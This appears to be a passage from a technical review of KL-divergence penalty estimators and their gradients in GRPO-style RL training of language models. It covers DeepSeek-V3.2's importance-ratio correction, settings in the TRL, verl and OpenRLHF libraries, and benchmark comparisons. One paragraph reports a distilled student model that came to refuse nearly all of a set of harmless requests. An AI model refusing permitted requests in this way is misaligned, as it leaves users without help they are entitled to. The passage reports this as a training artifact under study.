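On their own, both penalties are smallest when the policy equals the reference. Once a reward pulls the other way, they balance it at different points. Tang and Munos give the policy that maximizes E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π_ref, π), where r(x,y) is the reward:

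π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / ( c(x) − r(x,y) )

The constant c(x) is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the formula. With the intended penalty, the optimum is instead π_ref · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1, the intended penalty, KL(π, π_ref), leaves the better response with a probability of 0.73, and the penalty that k3 imposes, KL(π_ref, π), leaves it with 0.71. At β = 0.1, the intended penalty leaves the worse response with a probability of about 0.005 percent, while k3's penalty leaves it with 4.8 percent, roughly a thousand times as much. As β shrinks, the worse response's probability falls exponentially in 1/β under the intended penalty, but only in proportion to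 β under k3's. The k3 penalty therefore preserves alternatives much better, at least at the optimum, and a value of β tuned for one penalty has a different effect under the other.

Tang and Munos tested these predictions on the same kind of random policies they had used to compare the estimates, which are small enough that the exact gradient can be used as the standard. As they averaged more samples, the error of the correct gradient estimate kept falling, while the error with k1 or k3 in the loss levelled off, as expected from a biased estimate.

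They then trained a policy only to minimize KL(π, π_ref), with four samples per step. The divergence fell steadily with the correct estimate and more slowly with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss it rose, probably because updates that are pure noise move the parameters at random.

In the last experiment, each outcome had a random reward and the policy started at the reference. Tang and Munos measured how far the policy still diverged from the optimum of the intended objective after training. The correct gradient brought the policy closer to this optimum, and closer still when each step used 16 or 64 samples instead of four. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy made no such progress. For k3, they also measured the distance to the optimum of a different objective, which uses KL(π_ref, π) as the penalty. The policy was converging to that optimum, and the distance shrank as the number of samples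 grew.

### The effect of a token on later tokens

The table covers a single choice of token. A response is a chain of choices, and each one determines which prefixes the model will face later. Write ℓₜ for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) at position t and gₜ for the score of the token there. Treating the whole response as one sample gives

∇KL(π, π_ref) = E[ (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) · (g₁ + … + gₙ) ]

Multiplying this out pairs every log-ratio with every score. The pairs in which the log-ratio comes before the score average to zero, because once the prefix is fixed the earlier log-ratio is a constant and the score averages to zero. Removing them leaves what Tang and Munos call the cumulative estimate:

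∇KL(π, π_ref) = E[ Σₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ) · gₜ ]

In the full gradient, each token's score is multiplied by its own log-ratio plus all the later ones. Code that adds k2 to the loss at each position computes only Σₜ ℓₜgₜ, which omits the later log-ratios, so even the best way of placing the penalty in the loss gives only part of the gradient. The divergence can also be written as a sum over prefixes, where each term is the probability of reaching the prefix times the next-token divergence there. *GR-OPD* (2026) applies the product rule to this sum. The gradient of a per-token loss includes the derivatives of the next-token divergences but not those of the probabilities of reaching the prefixes.

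A two-token response shows the difference. At the first position, the policy and the reference both choose A or B with equal probability. After A, they also agree on the second token. After B, they disagree as in the main example, with a divergence of 0.193. The total divergence is half of that, 0.096. A per-token loss has zero gradient at the first position because the two models already match there. The full gradient for B's logit is 0.5 · (0.193 − 0.096) = 0.048, so training makes B less likely, because the policy differs from the reference after B.

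Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward by treating the complete response as one action. The equivalence holds if code squares the log-ratio of the whole response. Per-token code instead squares each token's log-ratio and adds the squares, so its gradient lacks the terms for later tokens and the two penalties differ.

When k3 is used in the loss, each position contributes the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) for the next token. But the prefixes come from the policy, and KL(π_ref, π) over whole responses requires prefixes from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't even a partial gradient of any established divergence between response distributions.

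With k1 in the reward, the gradient is complete as long as the code credits each token with the penalties on later tokens. Shah and colleagues tested this on short binary sequences, using a model simple enough that they could calculate the exact gradient of the sequence-level divergence. The chance of each new 1 depended on how many 1s had already appeared. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, the gradient had little bias with k1 in the reward and the most bias with k3 in the reward. Both estimators also gave biased gradients when used in the loss.

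GRPO complicates this placement because it normalizes rewards within each group. If the code subtracts the KL penalty before normalization, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the penalty too. With two correct responses out of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a small penalty becomes more than twice as strong. If all eight responses earn the same reward, only the penalty varies within the group, and the division cancels its coefficient β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the objective. It shows that for rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's expected gradient is that of 2 · arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of a correct response, so subtracting a penalty from the reward is no longer the same as subtracting it from the objective.

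To fix this, they compute the advantage from the reward alone and then subtract β(ℓₜ + … + ℓₙ) from it at each position. This takes about ten extra lines of code and no extra runs of the model. On all six mathematics benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter model scored higher with this method than with the usual penalty in the loss, but a 4-billion-parameter model scored lower on four of them.

### Whether the full gradient is worth having

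The full gradient is correct for KL(π, π_ref), but it is much noisier because each token's update depends on everything that follows. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives worst-case limits on the variance when the log-ratios and scores are bounded. The limit grows with the square of the response length T for the per-token estimate and with T⁴ for the full one, so making a response ten times longer multiplies the first limit by 100 and the second by 10,000. Typical variance may be lower than these limits, but in a toy experiment it did rise as later tokens got more weight. A discount factor γ allows a compromise between the two estimates. In each token's update, the code multiplies the log-ratio k positions later by γᵏ, so setting γ to 0 gives the per-token estimate and setting it to 1 gives the full one.

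Much of the evidence on this choice comes from on-policy distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher on the student's own responses. Mathematically, it is the KL penalty without a reward, with the teacher as the reference. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the per-token estimator can be useful but should not be called an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level gradient.

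Strauss and colleagues argue that the full gradient can be harmful even without any noise, because it favors tokens after which the student already agrees with the teacher, however unlikely those tokens are under the teacher. They call this a future agreement bias and show that the full gradient at each position equals the per-token gradient toward an altered teacher. The altered teacher multiplies the probability of each token by exp(−D), where D is the divergence over the rest of the response after that token, and then rescales. In the two-token example, this lowers the reference's probability of B from 50 percent to 45. If D is 10 nats for one token and zero for another, the first token's probability falls by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the second's.

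In one of their experiments, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 8 billion that refused 17.5 percent of a set of harmless requests. The student refused nearly all of them after training with the full gradient, but not after training with the per-token versions. Presumably the student can easily continue a refusal as the teacher would, so starting one avoids a long answer on which they would differ. Strauss and colleagues also prove that the full gradient can take exponentially longer to reach a high success rate in a simple task of finding a path through a tree.

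These distillation results do not all carry over to the KL penalty. A student usually starts far from its teacher, while a policy in reinforcement learning starts at the reference, where every future divergence is zero. The bias can appear only after training has moved the policy, and a small β limits its influence. Even in distillation, the evidence is mixed. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match one with 70 billion, the full gradient reduced the sequence-level divergence faster than the best per-token version, especially with the cumulative estimate or a baseline to reduce the noise. But they measured only that divergence, which the full gradient is designed to reduce, and Strauss and colleagues show that reducing it does not always make the student behave more like the teacher.

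Zhang and Ba recommend the per-token gradient for long reasoning because the responses are long and the rewards are reliable. Their main evidence is that WARP, an existing method with a sequence-level penalty, scored far below GRPO on question answering with a search engine. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Repairing the per-token gradient

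If the goal is a correct gradient for each token, the repairs are simple. They rely on stop-gradient, written sg(·), an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when differentiating. Yao and colleagues describe a version of k3 that the training library verl calls k3+:

k3+ = k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3)

The first two terms cancel in value, so the code returns k3, which has the right average. The gradient comes only from the first term, so it is the gradient of k2, which is also right.

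Zhang and Ba get the same result by multiplying the estimate by w = π/sg(π), which always equals one but has the score as its gradient. By the product rule, the gradient of w · k3 then includes both the direct term and the missing sampling term. A simpler version, called K4, is w · sg(k1). On every sample, k3+, w · k3 and K4 have the same gradient as plain k2 in the loss. They differ from k2 only in value, so switching from k2 to one of them would give a project a better diagnostic but would not change training. When the samples come from an older policy, all of these formulas also need to be corrected by the importance ratio.

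Another of their estimators, K5, is for people who actually want to penalize KL(π_ref, π):

K5 = −sg(r) · log(π/π_ref) + log w

The value of K5 is r log r, which averages to KL(π_ref, π) over the policy's samples, or 0.223 in the example. Its gradient is (1 − r) times the score, the same as when k3 is used in the loss. Switching from k3 to K5 therefore leaves training unchanged, but the reported number now estimates the divergence that training reduces.

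All of these estimators use only the sampled token. Zhang and Ba's top-k estimator sums exactly over the k most likely tokens and samples one from the rest, and it needs an additional correction. The derivative of π · log(π/π_ref) is (log(π/π_ref) + 1)∇π. Over the full vocabulary, the "+1" terms cancel because the probabilities sum to one. The top-k sum includes these terms only for its k tokens, and the sampled remainder, which uses K4, has no such terms to cancel them. In the two-outcome example with k = 1, the exact part has a gradient of 0.235 and the sampled part 0.147. Their sum, 0.382, is too large by 0.160, the gradient of the top token's probability.

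The correction is to subtract

Δ = Σ (π − sg(π)), summed over the top k tokens

This term has zero value and exactly the unwanted gradient, so subtracting it returns the example to 0.222. For KL(π_ref, π), the error has the opposite sign, so the code adds Δ instead. Zhang and Ba prove that the corrected estimators have the right value and gradient on average for any k, and even for tokens that aren't the most likely ones.

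Without the correction, the penalty on KL(π, π_ref) also shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the others, which makes the policy more random. Zhang and Ba tried keeping this effect deliberately. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 36.4 percent with the corrected penalty on KL(π, π_ref) to 42.5 percent with the effect kept, about the same as the 42.3 percent from the penalty on KL(π_ref, π).

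## Samples from an older policy and the missing correction

The gradients in the last section are averages over responses sampled from the current policy. In practice, the responses come from the sampling policy π_old, which usually differs at least slightly from the current policy. GRPO corrects its reward term for this difference but not its KL term.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The most familiar cause, described earlier, is that training code takes several gradient steps on each batch. Asynchronous training widens the gap between the policy that generated the samples and the one being trained. Long responses take a long time to generate, so some systems keep one group of machines generating while another group trains. A response can then come from a policy several updates old by the time it is used for training. Shah and colleagues tested KL penalties in a setup like this.

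A mismatch can exist even before the first update, because text is generated with separate, faster software, which can compute slightly different probabilities than the training software does from the same weights. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a small numerical difference can switch a token to different subnetworks and change its probability abruptly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes preventing this by recording the subnetworks used in generation and reusing them in training. Samplers also often exclude very unlikely tokens, so DeepSeek's training code applies the same exclusions to π. For another stability measure, DeepSeek uses the probabilities returned by the generation software as π_old, so that the comparison with π covers both old weights and software differences.

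### The unweighted term

The importance ratio ρ = π/π_old turns an average over old samples into an average over current ones. For any quantity f,

E_old[ρ · f] = Σ π_old · (π/π_old) · f = Σ π · f = E[f]

where E_old averages over tokens from π_old and E over tokens from π. GRPO maximizes an average over old samples. Each token contributes the clipped reward term, in which ρ multiplies the advantage, minus β · k3, which has no such weight. Zhang and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and proposed multiplying k3 by the ratio. The unweighted version is still in use: *iGRPO* (2026) and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) both write their objectives that way.

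To see the effect, return to the two-outcome example, with policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and reference probabilities of 0.5 each. Suppose the samples come from an older policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The true divergence is 0.193, but k3 now averages 0.291. The average of k1 is −0.085, which is impossible for a KL divergence. With k3 in the loss, the expected gradient for the first token's logit is

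0.6 · 0.375 · 0.2 + 0.4 · (−1.5) · (−0.8) = 0.525

The gradient of KL(π, π_ref) is 0.222, but k3 in the loss gives 0.525 on the old samples. Of the excess, 0.078 is unrelated to the age of the samples, since k3 in the loss gives 0.300 even on fresh ones. The other 0.225 comes from the missing weight, because the second token has the multiplier with the larger magnitude, −1.5, and is twice as likely under the old policy as under the current one.

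This amount of staleness is extreme, with ratios of 1.33 and 0.5. If the old probabilities were 0.78 and 0.22, the gradient would be 0.323, and most of the error would come from k3 using the wrong KL direction. The missing weight can also make the penalty too weak. For example, the gradient is 0.188 if the old probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy has since moved back toward the reference. In every case the gradient is zero when π equals π_ref, because 1 − r is then zero for every token. The missing weight changes how strongly the penalty pulls, and on which tokens, but the penalty alone would still lead back to the reference.

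Old samples cause a worse error when k1 is in the loss. Its gradient averages zero on fresh samples but −0.2 on the old samples here. This is the negative of the gradient of KL(π_old, π), so the penalty pushes the policy away from the sampling policy, regardless of the reference.

### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* replaces k3 with ρ · k3. The result depends on differentiating the whole product. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π and ∇k3 = (1 − r) ∇log π,

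∇(ρ · k3) = ρ(r − 1 − log r) ∇log π + ρ(1 − r) ∇log π = ρ · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

The terms in r cancel. They have to, because ρ · r is π_ref/π_old, which contains no trainable parameters. Averaging over old samples removes ρ and leaves the per-token gradient of KL(π, π_ref). In the example,

0.6 · 1.333 · 0.470 · 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.5 · (−0.916) · (−0.8) = 0.222

The extra factor does two jobs at once, which Zhang and Ba separate. As a fixed weight, it corrects for the old samples. Its derivative supplies the sampling term that k3 in the loss lacks, and so changes the direction of the KL. If a programmer puts a stop-gradient on ρ, only the first correction remains:

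| Term in the loss | Multiplier of the score | Expected gradient with old samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | −0.200 |
| k2 | −log r | 0.350 |
| k3 | 1 − r | 0.525 |
| sg(ρ) · k2 | −ρ log r | 0.222 |
| sg(ρ) · k3 | ρ(1 − r) | 0.300 |
| ρ · k3, fully differentiated | −ρ log r | 0.222 |

Multiplying k3 by ρ changes training even on a completely fresh batch, because ρ, like Zhang and Ba's factor w, then equals one but still has a gradient. Using k2 with a fixed weight would work equally well.

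DeepSeek's main argument for the change concerns tokens to which the current policy gives a much lower probability than the reference does. For these tokens, k3 in the loss has an unbounded multiplier, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that the resulting noisy updates accumulate, make later samples worse and destabilize training. On fresh samples, a token's rarity partly compensates, because the multiplier grows like r but the token appears with probability π, and π · r is only π_ref. The updates are still noisy, but the token's contribution to their average is limited. An old sample contains the token with probability π_old instead, so that contribution becomes π_old · π_ref/π, which has no upper limit as π falls.

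The difference is extreme for a token with probability 0.1 under the reference, 0.05 under the sampling policy and 0.0001 under the current policy. Its multiplier is −999 with plain k3 and 0.002 · (−6.9), or about −0.014, with the correction. For any token that is more likely under the reference than under the current policy, the size of the corrected multiplier is at most π_ref/(e · π_old), which is 0.74 here, however far π falls. The multiplier can still be large for tokens that have become much more likely since the batch was sampled, because ρ is then large and DeepSeek's objective clips it only in the reward term. However, few such tokens are in the batch, because they had low probability under the sampling policy.

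The derivation is sound, but the practical benefit is harder to judge because DeepSeek introduces the correction alongside several other stability measures and doesn't report a run that differs only in the KL term. DeepSeek also says that some domains, such as mathematics, do well with a weak penalty or none, so the correction can matter little there.

Computing the exact sum over the vocabulary at a given position also avoids the weight. Zhang and Ba note that this sum uses the current policy's probabilities directly, so it doesn't matter which policy wrote the sampled token. Their top-k estimator sums k tokens exactly and needs a weight only for the one token it samples from the rest of the vocabulary.

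### What the correction leaves out

*DeepSeek-V3.2* calls its estimate unbiased, which is true for one token after a given prefix, but the prefixes still come from the older policy. In the earlier two-token response, where the policy starts with B half the time and differs from the reference only after B, the divergence is 0.096. If an older policy started with B 60 percent of the time, the corrected per-token estimates would average 0.116, and the gradient at the second position would be 20 percent too strong. Correcting this requires the first token's ratio, 0.5/0.6. In general, a correct weight at position t is the product of all the ratios up to and including t. GRPO's reward term makes the same approximation, weighting each token by its own ratio alone.

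The correction also leaves out a token's effect on later tokens, which is the other part of the sequence-level gradient. Yao and colleagues stress that this is a separate problem, because a weight changes which policy the average refers to but doesn't add the missing term. Their method subtracts the current and future log-ratios from the advantage, so the ratio multiplies both the penalty and the reward, and clipping applies to both. Once a token is clipped, the penalty no longer acts on it for the rest of that batch.

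For efficiency, their code uses log-probabilities saved when the responses were generated. The penalty therefore contains log(π_old/π_ref) instead of log(π/π_ref), and doesn't reflect later changes to the policy. In the single-token example, this gives a gradient of 0.065, even with the correct weight, because the old policy was much closer to the reference. With few updates per batch, the difference should be small.

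### Why training code avoids the full ratio

The complete correction for a response is the product ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₙ, and Shah and colleagues point out that its variance is high for long sequences. The growth is exponential. Suppose each token's ratio has a variance of 0.001 whatever came before it, so that it is typically off by about 3 percent. The variance of the product is

1.001ⁿ − 1

The variance of the whole-response weight is then 1.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 21,900 for one of 10,000. A common rule estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted samples by dividing the actual number by one plus this variance. By that rule, 8,192 responses of 10,000 tokens each are equivalent to less than one equally weighted sample. Using per-token ratios introduces some bias but keeps the weights near one.

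Some methods use the full ratio anyway. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula for the optimal policy, under which β · log(π/π_ref) for a whole response equals its reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. Its loss is the squared difference between β · log(π/π_ref) and an estimate of the advantage, so the KL penalty isn't a separate term. On old samples, the method multiplies this loss by the importance ratio for the whole response.

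They observe that this weight usually shrinks as responses get longer, because most tokens in an old sample have a ratio below one, and they see this as a useful push toward concise reasoning. The shrinkage and the high variance have the same cause. In the 10,000-token example, a typical weight is about 0.007, so a long correct solution will usually count for almost nothing. The average weight is still exactly one, so a few responses must have weights far above one.

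*DeepSeek-V3.2* takes a cruder approach and drops some stale responses from the reward term, though it keeps them in the KL term. The code averages log(π_old/π) over each response's tokens and drops the response if that average exceeds a threshold and the advantage is negative. The reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while a bad response that the current policy is unlikely to write can mislead it. DeepSeek found that this made some unstable runs more stable.

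### The regularized policy gradient framework

Zhang and colleagues treat GRPO's missing weight as one case of a broader problem, finding a loss that uses samples from an older policy but has exactly the gradient of the intended objective. Their framework, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), provides such losses for both directions of KL. Their penalties measure distance from π_old, which they periodically replace with the current policy, instead of from a permanently fixed reference. The trainer can save π_old's log-probabilities with the samples instead of keeping a second model in memory.

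For each direction there is an ordinary version and an "unnormalized" version. The unnormalized KL adds the difference between the two distributions' total probabilities, which is zero for a language model because both totals are one. On a single sample, however, that difference appears as r − 1. Zhang and colleagues show that k3 is exactly the unnormalized KL in sampled form, so the term Schulman added to reduce noise also has a meaning of its own. With ρ = π/π_old, the gradients of the penalties multiply the score by these amounts:

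| Penalty | Ordinary version | Unnormalized version |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π, π_old) | ρ(log ρ + 1) | ρ log ρ |
| KL(π_old, π) | −1 | ρ − 1 |

The two versions in each row have the same average, because ρ times the score averages to zero over old samples, but they differ in noise. When the policy has not yet moved, ρ is one and the unnormalized multipliers are zero for every token, while the ordinary multipliers are 1 and −1 and contribute only noise.

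Leaving out the weight is sometimes correct, as the second row also shows. KL(π_old, π) is an average over π_old, so samples from π_old need no weight. More generally, Amos points out that when the sampling distribution is fixed, there is no sampling term to omit. He lists StableReinforce, a 2026 method from Thinking Machines Lab that uses this divergence from the sampling policy to the policy in training.

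Each objective in the framework has two implementations. One is a loss that the code differentiates in full. The other, like the classic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, multiplies log π by a multiplier held constant with a stop-gradient. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two have the same gradient. Because large ratios make both noisy, they clip ρ, to between 0.8 and 1.28 in the main experiments, with an additional limit for negative advantages. They acknowledge that clipping reintroduces some bias, so the method they run no longer has the exact gradient they derive.

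In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,900 mathematics problems for 400 steps, with a context of 8,000 tokens. The tests were two years of AIME, an American high-school competition, with accuracy averaged over 32 responses per problem. They compared four RPG variants with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. These are the best scores during training, in percent:

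| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0 | 40.6 |
| DAPO | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| RPG, KL(π_old, π), differentiated in full | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| RPG, KL(π, π_old), differentiated in full | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RPG, KL(π_old, π), REINFORCE style | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| RPG, KL(π, π_old), REINFORCE style | 57.8 | 52.1 |

Neither direction of KL is consistently better. RPG's advantage over DAPO also depends on the benchmark. With a 4,000-token context, DAPO's final score on OlympiadBench was 51.6 percent, higher than the scores of all four RPG variants.

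These results are weak evidence about the effect of the missing weight. The RPG runs had a wider clipping range than the GRPO baseline, and, following DAPO, they filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard and penalized overlong responses. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001. At that setting, a token whose probability has risen by 20 percent since sampling incurs a penalty of about 0.00002, so the exact form of the penalty can hardly explain a gain of several points. Raising the coefficient to 0.001 made the results worse. The ablations vary the coefficient, the clipping range and the updates of π_old, but none removes only the weight.

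A penalty on distance from the sampling policy can matter more when its coefficient is larger. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch in its controlled experiments, so it had no earlier model to use as a reference. Its GRPO baseline instead penalized divergence from the policy that generated the batch, with β = 0.04. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks with a rare reward given only at the end, and the error rose as training went on. According to the paper, the penalty keeps the policy close to the data when several updates reuse the same batch. It limits staleness directly, whereas the importance ratio only corrects for staleness after it occurs.

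## What training libraries compute and how much the choice matters

Most projects use the KL penalty built into an open-source training library, where a few settings determine which of the gradients described above is used in training. The libraries differ, and it is often hard to tell from a setting's name what it does.

### The settings in current libraries

Hugging Face's TRL library applies no KL penalty in GRPO training by default. According to *GRPO Trainer*, the penalty's coefficient, β, defaults to zero, so the trainer doesn't load the reference model, which saves memory and time. Hugging Face justifies the default by pointing to reasoning recipes that trained models well without the penalty. The default was already zero in version 0.22.1 of the *TRL documentation*. For reproducing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, Hugging Face lists a β of 0.001.

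If the user sets β above zero, TRL adds k3 to the loss at every token. This term appears in the documentation as KL(π, π_ref), but on fresh samples its gradient is that of KL(π_ref, π) for the next token. An option, off by default, multiplies k3 by the importance ratio, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* proposes. If the code differentiates the ratio along with k3, the gradient becomes that of KL(π, π_ref), so the option matters even when the samples are fresh.

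TRL also takes only one optimization step per batch by default, so the importance ratio is one and clipping never takes effect. With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, only a small learning rate (10⁻⁶, falling linearly) and a cap on the size of the gradient limit each step. The trainer logs the KL only when β is above zero, so a user who keeps the defaults won't see how far the policy has moved.

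The verl library has separate switches for a KL penalty in the loss and one in the reward. Both are off in verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026. A comment beside the loss switch recommends turning it on for GRPO, which gives k3 in the loss with a coefficient of 0.001. Version 0.4.1 had the same settings. The reward switch gives k1, with a coefficient of 0.005 in the sample configuration but a default of 0.001 in the explanation further down the page, so anyone reporting "verl's default" should check the value in the run itself.

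Unlike TRL's default, verl's sample configuration makes four updates per batch. It collects responses to 1,024 prompts and updates on 256 prompts at a time. By the second update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, so clipping can take effect.

In verl, the option "kl" means k1, which has the correct gradient in the reward but no useful gradient in the loss. A user who copies the option from the reward setting to the loss setting therefore gets a penalty that adds only noise to the gradient. Adding a plus sign to the name of a loss estimator gives it the gradient of k2, so k1+ and k3+ both work in the loss.

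The other libraries vary more. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists separate settings for the estimator, the coefficient and whether the penalty goes in the loss. One OpenRLHF example command trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with k2 in the loss and a coefficient of 0.00001. This gives the correct per-token gradient, but when a token has become ten times as likely as under the reference model, the penalty lowers its advantage by only 0.000023. TorchRL, from the PyTorch project, uses per-token k3 in its GRPO loss.

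Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, the library of the research institute Ai2, as projects that differentiate a KL estimate directly. Open Instruct's faster GRPO trainer also skips any prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. Ai2 explains that the advantages are zero there, so the gradient is zero too. That is true without a KL penalty, but with one in the loss, those responses would still have a KL gradient, and skipping them removes the penalty on the prompts where no reward opposes it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows an Open Instruct run with β = 0 in which the code still logged the KL. Over about a million responses by a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward rose, while the KL rose and then fluctuated.

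The table gives the expected gradient of the main settings on fresh samples.

| Setting | What the code computes | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, defaults | no penalty | none |
| TRL, β above zero | k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref, π), per token |
| TRL, β above zero, ratio option on | ρ · k3 in the loss | KL(π, π_ref), per token |
| verl, defaults | no penalty | none |
| verl, loss switch on | k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref, π), per token |
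| verl, loss switch on, k3+ | k3 with the gradient of k2 | KL(π, π_ref), per token |
| verl, reward switch on | k1 in the reward | KL(π, π_ref), whole response |
| OpenRLHF, example command | k2 in the loss | KL(π, π_ref), per token |

Shah and colleagues recommend using k1 in the reward and give the settings for three libraries. In verl, the user turns on the reward switch and chooses "kl". In OpenRLHF, the user chooses k1 and leaves the loss option off. SkyRL has an equivalent pair of settings. They add that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss.

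These settings give the full gradient only if the code doesn't rescale the rewards afterwards. GRPO rescales them, including the penalty, when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Shah and colleagues used algorithms without this division, so a verl user who combines the recommended settings with ordinary GRPO advantages will not get the gradient they tested.

### The same β in two places

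Libraries also differ in how they average over tokens. By default, TRL averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to its settings, also lists a token average as the default. The original GRPO formula averages within each response first, so a token in a 100-token response has ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. When the KL penalty is in the loss, this choice scales each token's reward and KL terms equally, so it doesn't change the balance between them.

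Moving the penalty from the loss to the reward does change that balance. Take a response of 1,000 tokens in which every log-ratio is 0.01, for a total of 10 nats. With k3 in the loss, the penalty changes each token's advantage by about 0.01β. With k1 in the reward, the code subtracts 10β from the reward for the whole response, which affects the advantage of every token. The baseline removes the divergence typical for the prompt, but if this response is 2 nats above typical, about 2β remains at each token, 200 times the amount from the loss. A coefficient tuned for one placement may therefore be far too large or too small for the other.

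### Four configurations trained on mathematics

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these choices on language models. They tested k1 and k3, each in the loss and in the reward, and left out k2 because its average is biased. The two main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The reference was the model before this training.

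Shah and colleagues used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which takes the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as each response's baseline. The model wrote five responses per prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens, and every update used fresh samples. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | unstable at some values of β | unstable except at 0.1 |
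| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | stable | stable |
| k1 in the reward | stable, higher scores | stable, higher scores |

With k1 in the loss, the runs should have behaved like runs without a penalty, since the expected gradient of k1 is zero. The stable runs did, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise destabilized the others. The gradient of k1 is the score, so adding β · k1 to the loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, an RLOO advantage is never above 1, so at β = 1 the shifted advantage is never positive. Training then lowers the probability of every response it samples, or at best leaves it unchanged. If all five responses to a prompt are correct, it lowers the probability of all five. The effect of the shift would average out over enough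 samples, but five responses per prompt are very few.

But noise that grows with β doesn't fully explain the results. Llama was stable at β = 0.1 but unstable at 0.05, where the noise should be half as large. Some of these runs were probably stable or unstable by chance. The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen at 0.1, since the text describes it as stable but a figure caption describes it as unstable.

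The collapse with k3 in the reward is more consistent and fits the theory. As in the two-outcome example, this penalty can make an underused token even rarer, which raises the ratio r and makes the next penalty on that token larger. Because k3 grows with r itself, the penalty can eventually outweigh any reward of 0 or 1.

The most useful comparison is between the two stable configurations. After 250 steps, Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They averaged 32 answers per question and used three seeds. Models trained with k1 in the reward scored higher than those trained with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains were:

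| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so 6.21 percent would raise a score of 50 to about 53. Most of the benefit was outside mathematics for Qwen but within it for Llama. The results support using k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss in this setup, but they don't show that a correct gradient particularly helps generalization. The three science tests also have only about 350 questions altogether.

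A follow-up experiment is stronger evidence that the gradient is responsible. In theory, putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the full gradient. Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen at β = 0.1 for 150 steps. The model trained with k3 in both places beat the one with k3 in the loss alone and scored highest of all configurations on the science questions, though k1 in the reward was best on mathematics. k3 in the reward had ruined training when used alone, but it improved training when added to k3 in the loss, where it supplied the missing part of the gradient.

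But the missing part both corrects the direction of the KL and accounts for each token's effect on later tokens, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A run with k2 in the loss would have helped, since k2 has the right direction at each token but leaves out its effect on later tokens.

### Whether equal β makes a fair comparison

In both stable configurations, lower values of β gave higher scores. This makes the ranking harder to interpret, because a configuration could score higher simply by constraining the policy less at the same β.

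Shah and colleagues found that KL(π_ref, π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected, since that is roughly the divergence it penalizes. The policy's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They conclude that neither measurement directly explains the difference in scores. But the first is consistent with k3 in the loss constraining the policy more. Plotting each model's score against the divergence it reached would have been more informative than comparing runs with the same coefficient.

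Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which they trained on 15,000 generated problems. The model had to predict a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running the code. At β = 0.1, k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance, and the run with no penalty did best. With fresh samples and verifiable rewards, the main benefit of k1 in the reward may therefore be that it does less damage than the other penalties.

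Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same 7,500 MATH questions and plotted the training reward against KL(π, π_ref). With k1 in the loss, the policy moved further from the reference to earn the same reward at every value of β. The curves for k3 in the loss and for the correct gradient were almost the same at β = 0.001 and similar at other values. Tang and Munos attribute this similarity to the policy staying close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to agree. They expected the curves to differ in longer runs but did not test this.

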